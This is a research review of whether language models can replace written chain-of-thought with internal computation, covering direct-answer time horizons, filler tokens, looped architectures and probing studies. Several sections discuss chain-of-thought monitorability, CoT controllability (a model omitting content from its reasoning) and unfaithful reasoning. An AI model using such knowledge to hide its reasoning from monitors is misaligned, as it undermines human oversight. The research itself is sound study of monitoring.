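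Results from open models suggest that reasoning in the ordinary answer is not inherently worse than reasoning in a thinking phase. In tests by Koh and colleagues, QwQ-32B kept nearly all of its accuracy without a thinking phase by writing much longer answers. Qwen3-8B behaved more like Sol. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 63% on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, with thinking on and 24% with thinking off. It wrote an average of 4,062 tokens with thinking off, about a third of the 11,394 it wrote with thinking on.

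**Token count.** The scores in the table are quite consistent with an effect of length. Sol scored about 80% when it wrote between 1,600 and 1,900 tokens, whether in its thinking phase or in the other field. At about 3,400 tokens it scored around 92% in both. Its ordinary answers were shorter than any of these and scored much lower. No condition tested the ordinary answer at 2,000 tokens or more, so the data cannot separate the effect of where Sol wrote from the effect of how much it wrote.

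Length predicts accuracy less well on Humanity's Last Exam. Sol scored 27% with 819 tokens in its thinking phase, 25% with 3,293 tokens there, and 23% with 2,106 tokens in the other field. These differences amount to a few questions, but there is no sign that thousands of additional tokens helped.

Extra tokens probably matter only when they contain useful work. Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, paired shorter and longer responses in which the same model followed the same plan. The additional tokens barely changed accuracy for any independently trained reasoning model, and where longer responses helped, the gain tracked the checking they contained. So brevity and token count are probably parts of one explanation. Sol's ordinary answers are short because they leave out the trial and error that its thinking phase and the other field contain.

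Asking for steps may still be worthwhile with models that don't use a thinking phase by default. GPT-5.4's default effort level is "none", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* advises developers who use this setting to encourage the model to think or outline its steps before answering. Sol's results suggest that this advice may recover only part of the gain from low effort. On mathematics, low effort raised Sol's accuracy by 53.8 points over thinking off, while a plain request for steps raised it by 11.3.

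### Asking for visible steps when thinking is already on

The reverse experiment leaves the thinking phase on and also asks for visible steps. These steps should add little if the model has already solved the problem in the thinking phase, and most results on strong models fit that prediction. Step-by-step prompts made no meaningful difference to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in Ku's tests. In tests by Meincke and colleagues, such prompts slightly lowered Gemini Flash 2.5's accuracy.

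Visible steps may do more harm on some programming tasks. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested six models on code problems with and without a CoT prompt. On the MHPP benchmark, GPT-5-mini scored 49.0% with the prompt and 55.2% without it. The effect varied by model and task, and the study did not find CoT prompts harmful in general. Liu and colleagues point out that a longer chain of thought contains more intermediate commitments, each of which can lead to errors in the code. If a model already thinks before it answers, a visible plan may add such commitments after most of the useful reasoning is done.

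Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested seven open reasoning models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) on six sets of mathematics problems. They ran the models without a CoT prompt, with the sentence "Let's think step by step", and with five worked examples. CoT prompts improved accuracy in 72% of the comparisons, sometimes by a lot. R1-Distill-32B's accuracy on MATH rose from 42.3% to 75.6% with the sentence alone, and to 79.0% with the examples.

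However, the CoT prompts seem to have helped by correcting a thinking phase that often failed without them. Without a CoT prompt, many responses contained fewer than 30 thinking tokens, so a prompt that made the model reason at all would have produced a large gain. Other responses reflected excessively. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-32B wrote an average of 414 reflections such as "Wait" per question and solved only 10% of the problems. With five examples, it wrote fewer than three per question and solved 43.3%.

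R1-Distill-8B did much better without a CoT prompt, and its results look more like those of stronger models. Its MATH score rose only a few points with either prompt. On AIME 2024, its score fell from 36.7% to 3.3% with the step-by-step sentence and to 23.3% with the examples. AIME has only 30 problems, but a drop from 11 correct answers to 1 is hard to explain by chance.

These prompts also changed the thinking phase. With worked examples, the R1 models' correct responses clustered at around 100 thinking tokens, because the models imitated the length of the examples. The experiment therefore compared thinking phases of different lengths and styles, rather than thinking alone with thinking plus visible steps.

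The same problem affects current models. The company Raindrop measured how wording changes token use at different effort levels. Adding "think hard" to the user's message raised GPT-5.6 Sol's total tokens from 212 to 320 at low effort, and from 283 to 422 at maximum effort. At low effort with "think hard", the model wrote 114 thinking tokens, about the same as the 113 at high effort without those words. So if a step-by-step prompt improves accuracy with thinking on, the cause may be a longer thinking phase rather than the visible steps.

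A small gain from step-by-step prompting can also mean that the model would have written the steps anyway. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) tested models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that step-by-step prompts now give much smaller gains than in earlier work. It attributes this to models writing out their reasoning without being asked. If so, the small gain reflects how little the prompt changes the response, and the steps may still be essential.

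Luo and colleagues combined the separate field with the thinking phase on the 47 shortlist problems. At high effort, Sol solved 44, which was no improvement on thinking alone. Without the field, it had missed only two of the full set of 80, so it must have solved at least 45 of these 47. At the highest effort level they tested, Sol solved all 47 with the two combined. Astra solved all 47 at both effort levels.

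With the combination at high effort, Sol wrote an average of 15,044 tokens in the other field, and Astra wrote 5,775. Since most of Sol's runs recorded no thinking tokens, the effort setting must have lengthened the reasoning in the other field too. Only 18 of Astra's 47 high-effort runs recorded no thinking tokens. The reported summaries suggest that Astra's late thinking sometimes just organised a finished solution, but sometimes included more checking or derivation.

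### Two places for the same work

The thinking phase and the separate field look like close substitutes on mathematics and code, as long as the model writes the same kind of exploratory text in both. A model can also reason this way in its ordinary answer, as QwQ-32B did, but Sol did not, even when asked. A low score after a request for visible steps may therefore reflect how the model learned to write answers rather than a limit on visible reasoning.

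Written reasoning can also help a model that did not write it. Luo and colleagues gave one model's reasoning, without its final answer, to another model with thinking off. With text from Sol or Opus 4.8, every recipient scored nearly as well as the model that wrote it. Astra's much shorter text worked well for strong recipients but less well for weak ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18 of the 80 problems wrong after reading Astra's text, although the text stated the correct answer in 15 of those cases. Because the reasoning often includes the result even with the final answer removed, this experiment mostly tests whether a model can follow and use the text, not whether it could have worked out the steps.

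Reasoning does not necessarily get shorter when it moves into the visible answer. On mathematics, Sonnet 5 wrote an average of 27,846 tokens in its thinking phase and 27,851 when it reasoned in the visible answer, including the final answer itself. Opus 4.8 wrote about a third less when its reasoning was moved, 16,283 tokens instead of 24,087, and solved one fewer problem.

The model wrote out its intermediate results in both high-scoring conditions, so these recovery fractions don't measure whether latent computation can replace written steps. A fraction of 1.0 means only that it did not matter where the model wrote those results. The model could reach 1.0 whether it could have solved most of the problems in its activations or none of them. Of the three scores, only the one with thinking off bears on this question, and leaked reasoning makes Sol's 25.0% a poor estimate.

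Differences between models are no better evidence. Astra and Sol both solved 97.5% of the mathematics problems with thinking on, but Astra used an average of 2,903 thinking tokens and Sol used 5,526. Luo and colleagues suggest that Astra does elementary steps internally and writes only the more important ones. They also found that Astra explores fewer alternatives. When they mapped the reasoning in the other field as a tree of steps, the median tree had 27 steps for Astra and 60 for Sol, with similar depth. Astra may therefore use fewer tokens because it chooses the right approach sooner, even if it does no more internal computation per token than Sol.

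## Asking for an answer with no written reasoning

Researchers can test how much a model can work out in its activations by requiring direct answers and making the problems harder until the model fails. This is a better test than counting tokens, since a low count does not show that limit. For puzzles like the five cups, the number of steps measures difficulty well, but nobody knows the serial depth of a competition problem or a chess position. Researchers therefore often measure difficulty by the time a person would need, which puts very different tasks on one scale.

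### The no-CoT time horizon

A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long a person takes on problems that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. If the horizon is 4 minutes, the model's direct answers are right on about half of the problems that take a person 4 minutes. The model itself may answer in under a second, and its internal computation need not follow the steps a person would take.

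To estimate the horizon, researchers record how long each problem takes a person and whether the model solved it. They then fit a logistic curve, which assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Suppose the fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 2 − log₂(minutes)

A log-odds value x corresponds to a success rate of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

| Human time | Log-odds | Success rate |
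|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 88% |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 4 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 minutes | −1 | 27% |
| 16 minutes | −2 | 12% |

The 50% horizon is 4 minutes, where the log-odds are zero. Someone who needs more reliable answers could use the 80% horizon, which is about 1.5 minutes on the same curve.

The scores first need correcting for lucky guesses. On questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so the corrected score is (raw score − 25) ÷ 75. A raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

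The horizon is less precise when the curve is shallow, because a small error in accuracy then causes a large error in the horizon. In the example, the log-odds fall by 1 with each doubling of the human time, so the horizon would double only if success on 4-minute problems rose from 50% to 73%. If the log-odds fell by only 0.2 per doubling, a rise from 50% to 55% would be enough.

### GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks

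This problem affects the most detailed public estimate for a current model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra on 37 benchmarks in September. On 31 of them, the model had to answer with a single token. The other six, which include program-writing tasks, require longer output, and the early parts of a program can help the model write the rest. The single-token results are therefore a cleaner measure of internal computation.

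Users cannot turn off Astra's thinking, so the researchers set it to low effort and used a system prompt to require the final answer as the first token. They recorded zero thinking tokens.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where its accuracy starts to drop. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how the researchers handled these limits.

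| Short-answer benchmarks in the fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours | 1 minute |
| Only those where performance varied between questions | 9.2 minutes | – |
| All 31, plus ten hypothetical ones with a score of zero | 18.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

With the real benchmarks alone, the log-odds fall by only about 0.19 per doubling, and the 95% interval runs from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The hypothetical benchmarks contain problems that would take a person 2 to 96 hours. The researchers assumed that Astra would solve none of them, partly because it already does badly on some much shorter puzzles. Adding these benchmarks to the fit narrows the interval to 8 minutes to 1 hour.

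A reader of the post objected that the curve fitted to the real data does not predict zero scores on long tasks, and asked what other evidence supports assuming them. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when the model solves nearly everything. Both points are reasonable, but the narrower interval depends on unmeasured results. If the researchers add only three hypothetical benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate is 43 minutes and the interval runs from 10 minutes to 5 hours. Overall, they judge that the horizon lies between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The 80% horizon changes much less, because it falls within the range of tasks that Astra attempted.

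For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the estimate on a nearly identical set of benchmarks was 3 minutes, with an interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. The two models' intervals overlap, so the horizons alone are weak evidence of progress, and the models' accuracies on the same benchmarks are stronger evidence.

| Benchmark (direct answers) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract reasoning | 28% | 92% |
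| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Test-case prediction | 54% | 98% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 points. The comparison is inexact because GPT-5.5 had a different system prompt and answered each question eight times, while Astra answered once. A better prompt might explain a few points, but probably not a rise from 1% to 55%. Astra is reportedly a looped model, which may explain part of the rise.

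The same team had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. If their estimate for Astra is about right, progress on direct answers is several years ahead of that forecast.

Astra's horizon for the whole suite is also a poor guide to how it will do on a particular kind of problem, because horizons vary widely between tasks. Sixteen benchmarks had enough variation for a usable separate estimate, and these estimates ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task in which the model monitors an agent's actions. The median of the listed estimates is about 4 minutes, although the post's commentary gives it as 2 to 3 minutes.

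### The AI Security Institute's mathematics estimate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also estimated Astra's time horizon on mathematics without written steps, but secondhand accounts of its figure differ. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites 30 minutes. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives about 40 minutes. It describes the results in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which summarizes the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

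According to 凤凰网科技, the 40 minutes is the time a strong competition student would need, and no model AISI had previously tested got beyond about 6 minutes. Both numbers are estimates of how hard the problems are. The 30-minute figure may come from an earlier round of testing, so neither it nor the 40-minute figure should carry much weight until someone reconciles them.

Both figures are close to Astra's median horizon of 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41 minutes) on the competition mathematics problems in the 37-benchmark suite. All three estimates cover only mathematics and could easily be too high for other subjects.

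### What can bias a horizon

Any error in the human times carries over to the horizon. If every problem takes people twice as long as the researchers assumed, the true horizon is twice the reported one. The choice of people matters just as much, because a problem that takes a competition student 10 minutes might take most adults hours, and some would never solve it. Random errors, by contrast, mix easy problems with hard ones at each recorded time, which makes the curve shallower and the horizon less certain.

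How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to its serial depth. A person may spend most of an hour reading a long log, while a model processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. A small KenKen may take a person only a few minutes, but solving it involves trying numbers and undoing mistakes, with each attempt depending on the one before. This may be why Astra's horizon is hours long on one task and seconds long on another.

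**Memorised problems.** Memorised answers make the measured horizon too long. Suppose the model in the 4-minute example has memorised a quarter of the problems at every length and always gets them right. On 16-minute problems, it would score 25% + 0.75 × 12%, or 34%, instead of 12%. Its success rate would fall to 50% at about 6.5 minutes instead of 4. If it had memorised half of the problems, its success rate would never fall below 50%, so it would have no finite horizon.

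Memorization is a particular concern for competition mathematics, where many solutions are public. Researchers can test for it by comparing the model's direct answers on problems published before and after its training cutoff. If the answers are much worse on newer problems than on older ones that take people equally long to solve, the model probably memorized some of the older ones.

**Unfamiliar answer formats.** Lack of practice with immediate answers makes the measured horizon too short, and the wording of the prompt can also affect it. The researchers instructed Astra not to plan, verify or reconsider, and they say this helped to elicit direct answers. They did not try other methods, such as varying the worked examples in the prompt, so Astra might do better with a different prompt. Strict formats also affect tasks unequally, because a model can easily give a letter as its first token,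 but if the answer takes several tokens, it can do some of the work after it has started writing.

On well-known problems, memorisation could make the measured horizon too long and the format could make it too short, so the total error could go in either direction.

### Perplexity and direct answers

A better base model may make a model better at direct answers, which could help explain the differences between GPT-5.5 and Astra. A base model is the model after it has learned to predict large amounts of text and before developers train it to follow instructions or reason.

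Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text. The researcher shows it some text from outside its training data and notes the probability it gave to each token that came next. With n tokens and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, meaning that on average it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

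OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on its main evaluation set, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A later model reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the models' typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how different stages of development affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. CoT controllability is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, for example by leaving something out when told to. They treat both abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model's reasoning is to monitor.

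| What changes | What the OpenAI study found |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity in the base model | Better reasoning without CoT |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better reasoning without CoT |
| Reinforcement learning | Can make CoT more controllable |
| Training on model-generated data | Can make CoT more controllable |

In this study, the improvement in direct answers therefore comes from the base model and the architecture. The study's main findings link reinforcement learning to a different ability, control over the written text. This makes sense if reinforcement learning mostly rewards a model for using its written steps well, since that doesn't necessarily improve what it can do without them.

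draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a compilation posted on the forum LessWrong in December, reaches the same conclusion about base models. It describes a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without CoT. The post is a useful second look at the relation but not an independent replication, because it draws on published evidence and points to OpenAI's own data.

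A plausible reason for the relation is that ordinary text often leaves out steps. A textbook may state the result of a calculation without the working, and a novel may name the culprit many pages after the last clue. A model has to work out the missing steps in its activations to predict the next token in such places. A base model that predicts this kind of text better has probably become better at working out steps internally.

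But a model with lower perplexity usually differs in other ways. It may have more layers, or it may have seen more text and remember more answers. A correlation across finished models does not show which of these differences is responsible. It would help to compare models with the same architecture at several points during training, using newly written problems.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens and on which text the company uses. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions over the same passage, so its perplexity per token will be higher even if it predicts the passage equally well.

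A sharper test would be to compare GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 when both answer without written reasoning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published scores as showing that the two models differ little in pretraining, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far better when it can reason in writing. If only perplexity mattered, GPT-5.2's direct answers should be little better than GPT-4's. A large improvement would show that later training or other changes also matter.

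### Combining several facts without writing them down

Questions that link several facts are a simpler test of latent computation than competition problems, because the researcher knows the intermediate steps. The earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas is called a two-hop question because it links two facts. Researchers can make such questions harder by adding links.

A model may give a wrong answer because it failed to recall one of the facts, even if it can combine them. If it recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will have all the facts for a two-hop question 81% of the time and for a four-hop question only 66% of the time. A good experiment therefore tests the model on each fact separately and analyses the questions for which it knows every fact.

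A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might answer "Austin" without identifying the state. Lindsey and colleagues checked for this by changing the model's internal representation of the state. Researchers can also make such a shortcut unlikely without examining the model's internals, by choosing facts that rarely appear together.

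Recent models have improved greatly at following links. On the n-hop lookup benchmark, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports scores of 63% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Astra, even with ten links. Looking up links is probably easier than recalling obscure facts, so this result may not extend to questions about the world. On hand-picked questions that require recalling several facts, Astra does much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still does badly on some.

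It would be hard to explain how Astra followed ten links without an error if each link needed its own written step. Finding Astra's limit would require testing it on longer chains.

### How far ahead a model plans while it writes

If a model can work out some answers without writing, it might already have the answer when it starts writing its steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such early answers in the model's activations. They call the distance a model plans ahead its latent planning horizon. This distance refers to future text, unlike the no-CoT time horizon, which is measured in human minutes.

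Their method, Tele-Lens, uses probes, small networks trained to read information from a model's activations. At each token of the written reasoning, the probes predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. Each layer has its own probe, trained on up to 4,000 problems per task and tested on 500 more.

The researchers used 12 tasks to test Qwen3-32B with its thinking phase on and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 model wrote about a tenth as much as Qwen3 and reasoned more steadily, so they treated its planning as an upper bound for these tasks.

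Three of the tasks require an explicit procedure. In Parity, the model must decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it must decide whether a path connects two points in a network. In the third, it must find the last digit of the largest sum that a subsequence can have. Direct answers to Parity and Cycle were about as accurate as random guesses.

For all three tasks, the probes could not predict the answer at the start of the written reasoning. On Parity, their accuracy stayed around 50%, the rate expected from guessing, while the model counted, and exceeded 90% only after the model had counted the last digit. On Cycle, the probes could predict the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. The models evidently worked out these answers step by step as they wrote.

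Xu and colleagues connect the failure of direct answers to the limits of transformers, but a single forward pass is in principle enough for Parity, which only requires tracking whether a count is even or odd. The models may instead have failed on Parity because they hadn't learned to do this in one pass.

On easier tasks, the probes detected a rough signal of the answer near the start of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues show in their conference slides that this signal predicted the answer less accurately than the models did when they had to answer at once. The probes may have missed some of the information, or the model may not work out the answer early when it is about to write the steps anyway.

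The probes also predicted tokens less accurately the further ahead they were, and their predictions of the total length were unreliable. Where they could predict the length, they may have used a shortcut, such as the length of the input. Still, the early signal let Xu and colleagues skip the written reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, with only a small drop in overall accuracy.

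These results don't contradict the long horizons reported for Astra. The models were much smaller, and the probes measured what they compute while writing, which may be less than they can compute when they aren't allowed to write. Running the same probes on a model that does well on Parity and Cycle without written reasoning would help test this. If the answer were still unreadable until the last step, the model would be leaving an ability unused whenever it can write.

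### Being able to do without the text and ignoring it

A correct direct answer shows that a model can solve a problem without writing, but the model may still use its written steps when it does write them. In the earlier example, (4 + 5) × 3, a strong model can answer 27 directly. Suppose it instead writes "4 + 5 = 9", a researcher changes the 9 to 8, and the model continues from there. If it then answers 24, it used the written text.

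If the model still answers 27, its answer may not depend on the text, or it may have corrected the error. The researcher can distinguish these cases by reading what the model writes next, or by deleting the step instead of changing it. Replacing all the steps with filler, as He and Fan did, is a stronger test, because a model whose answers don't depend on its text should lose no accuracy.

Written steps can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found this on realistic prompts with no artificial bias. They asked models to compare two things, then reversed the two and asked again in a separate conversation. Models sometimes gave contradictory answers, each with a plausible argument. At least one argument in each such pair must be wrong, and the model may have chosen its answers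 for a reason that appears in neither.

That finding concerns what the text reveals and doesn't estimate no-CoT capability. A model might write a misleading argument for a question it could have answered directly, or for one it can't answer reliably at all. And a model with a 30-minute horizon might follow its written steps closely on a 1-minute problem. Researchers need direct answers to measure the horizon, but to measure how much a model relies on the text, they need to change the text and see what happens to the answer.

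## Replacing written steps with more internal computation

A direct-answer test measures what a model can do with the latent computation it already has. To test substitution, researchers have to give the model more latent computation and check whether it can then do without written steps. They have tried adding meaningless tokens before the answer, passing the activations through the same layers several times, and training models to reason in activations or invented symbols.

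The methods differ in whether the extra work allows longer chains of dependent steps or only more work side by side.

| What comes between the question and the answer | Can it extend a chain of dependent steps? |
|---|---|
| Filler tokens, such as a row of dots | No, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed |
| Extra loops through the same layers | Yes, because each loop starts from the result of the previous one |
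| Latent thoughts, which are activations fed back in as input | Yes, through the activations |
| Abstract tokens, which the model picks from an invented vocabulary | Yes, through the choice of token |
| Ordinary written steps | Yes, through the text |

### Why filler tokens add only parallel work

Suppose a researcher puts 100 dots between a question and the model's answer. Each dot adds a position that every layer processes. At each dot, the model can attend to the question and compute intermediate results, which it can then use at the position where it answers.

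Unlike a written "9", a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer, because it would have been a dot whatever the model had computed. So 100 dots give the model 100 more places to compute, but the number of layers still limits its longest chain of dependent steps. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that even a polynomial number of filler tokens leaves a transformer in TC⁰, the same complexity class that limits it when it answers directly. If the usual conjecture holds, filler can't enable a model to track the five cups through arbitrarily many swaps.

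Filler can help when a problem has many small parts that do not depend on one another. Pfau and colleagues used one called 3SUM. In its simplest form, the task is to decide whether any three digits in a list add up to a multiple of 10. For 3, 5, 8 and 9 the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 + 9 = 20. At one filler dot, the model can add 3 and 8 and check the list for a 9, while it tests the other pairs at other dots. At the answer position, it checks whether any of the pairs worked. A longer list requires more dots but the same number of rounds of computation.

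The researchers trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters from scratch on a harder version of the task, in which each item was a group of three digits. With lists of 12 items, the model reached 100% accuracy with filler. Without filler it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the data. With lists of six items, it could learn the task with or without filler.

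On a second task, which involved decoding the input and then matching pairs, the model scored 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. Filler produced about 91% of the gain from written steps.

These models learned to use filler only when they also trained on written solutions whose steps could run in parallel. Half of their training examples contained filler, and the other half contained these solutions, which listed the sum of every pair. The model could learn the method from the text and then carry it out over the filler tokens. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler alone, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not help either. Each filler token replaced one written token, so the amount of computation was about the same with filler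 as with written solutions. The experiment shows that a tiny model trained for the purpose can replace written steps with filler on a parallel problem.

### Filler tokens in models that never trained with them

Filler did not help commercial models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but it does help more recent ones. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, and adding filler text that counted upwards raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Redwood Research also found that filler greatly improved the most capable models' performance on questions that link two or three facts.

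In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, that had not been trained to use filler. The prompts contained five worked examples with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
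| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Because DeepSeek V3's weights are open, the researchers could examine its internal computation with the logit lens, a technique that translates the activations at a given layer into the tokens they most resemble. When the model had to recall and add two numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, usually both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

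They also copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one question into another that differed only in the fact to recall. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate tokens, so the activations at the dots affect the answer.

The large gain on systems of equations is consistent with the theory. Solving them takes a chain of dependent steps, but the chain is short enough for a deep model, which already solved some of the systems without filler. With filler, the logit lens showed the intermediate values in the same order from layer to layer as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler probably helps the model make better use of the depth it has. This evidence is only suggestive, because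 it comes from a visual comparison on a single task.

The gains vary greatly between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with a filler that counted from 1 to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on nested arithmetic, and Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is less reliable because the researchers could not insert the filler into that model's response themselves.

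Some of the improvement from filler does not come from working on the question. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, so those positions had no access to the numbers being multiplied. The filler still raised accuracy on multiplication without worked examples, possibly by changing where the model attended. Filler can also lower accuracy by changing the format of the answer. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied correctly about 90% of the time, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals or fruits, because the model stopped giving short answers.

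A gain from filler is therefore an imperfect measure of extra latent computation. These tests are still the best evidence on existing models, because the models were not retrained. They suggest that some models have latent capacity that a plain direct-answer test misses. That capacity is limited, and Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains are small compared with those from written steps on the same problems. None of these tests equalized total computation across conditions. A model with filler does more computation than one that answers directly, and the researchers did not compare the filler with a written chain of the same length.

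### How a looped model works

Raschka, who writes about model architectures, uses Nanbeige4.2-3B as an example of a looped model. This small open-weight model has 22 layers. The activations from the last layer go back to the first for a second pass, so each token gets 44 layers' worth of computation.

Looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not the amount of computation. The model stores the weights of only 22 layers, but processing a token takes about as much computation as in an ordinary model with 44. It also needs as much memory as the 44-layer model for the stored activations of earlier tokens, because each loop produces different ones.

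Unlike filler, looping lengthens the chain of dependent steps, since the second loop starts from the output of the first. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer without being turned into a token.

### What the loop-simulation theorem proves

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that for any transformer that writes T steps and then answers, there is a looped transformer that gives the same answer after T loops without writing the steps. The looped transformer has a constant number of extra layers in its loop, a few more attention heads and slightly longer activation vectors.

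The construction places T dummy tokens after the question, one for each step that the original model would have written.

1. In the first loop, the looped model computes what the original model would write first. Extra layers convert this into the activations that the written token would have had as input.
2. An attention layer moves the result one place to the right, to the first dummy position.
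3. In the second loop, the model uses that position to compute the second step, and so on. A counter keeps track of the loop number and protects the steps that are already finished.

The theorem assumes that the original model always picks the most likely next token, whereas real models usually sample. It proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Each loop must also contain the full depth of the original model, plus the extra layers.

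This kind of simulation saves no steps, since a chain of 100 written steps takes 100 loops. If each loop also processes all 100 dummy positions, the model makes 10,000 position updates, and only one per loop matters. An ordinary model that stores its earlier activations needs about 100 updates. The theorem shows that loops can in principle replace text, but they have a practical advantage only if the model does several steps in one loop.

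More internal computation can replace written steps on some problems. Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a single layer, looped about log₂ n times, can combine n rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. In the five-cup example, tracking 64 swaps would take about six loops instead of 64 written lines.

### Experiments with extra loops

Saunshi and colleagues first tested small models trained to answer directly. A one-layer model had 0.0% accuracy at adding 32 three-digit numbers. Looping the layer 12 times raised accuracy to 99.6%, almost matching a model with 12 separate layers.

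They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The full-size model had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. The looped models had fewer layers but ran them several times, to match the full-size model's computation per token.

| Model | Layers applied per token | Perplexity | Recalled facts | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 4 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
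| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 12 layers | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 24 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

The simple reasoning tasks involve following assignments such as "a = 1, c = a", and even four layers looped six times did better on them than 24 separate layers. The looped models were worse at recalling facts because they had fewer parameters to store them in. On word problems, 12 layers looped twice beat the full-size model, but a variant that looped only the middle layers scored 28.3, so the advantage seems to depend on how the layers are looped.

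Both looped models in the table had higher perplexity than the 24-layer model but did better on the simple reasoning tasks. When models have different architectures, perplexity is probably a less useful guide to how well they answer directly.

Extra loops helped in every category when the models had the same layers, which is the important comparison for substitution. However, Saunshi and colleagues matched the looped models' computation only to that of the 24-layer model, and did not compare loops with the same amount of computation spent on written steps.

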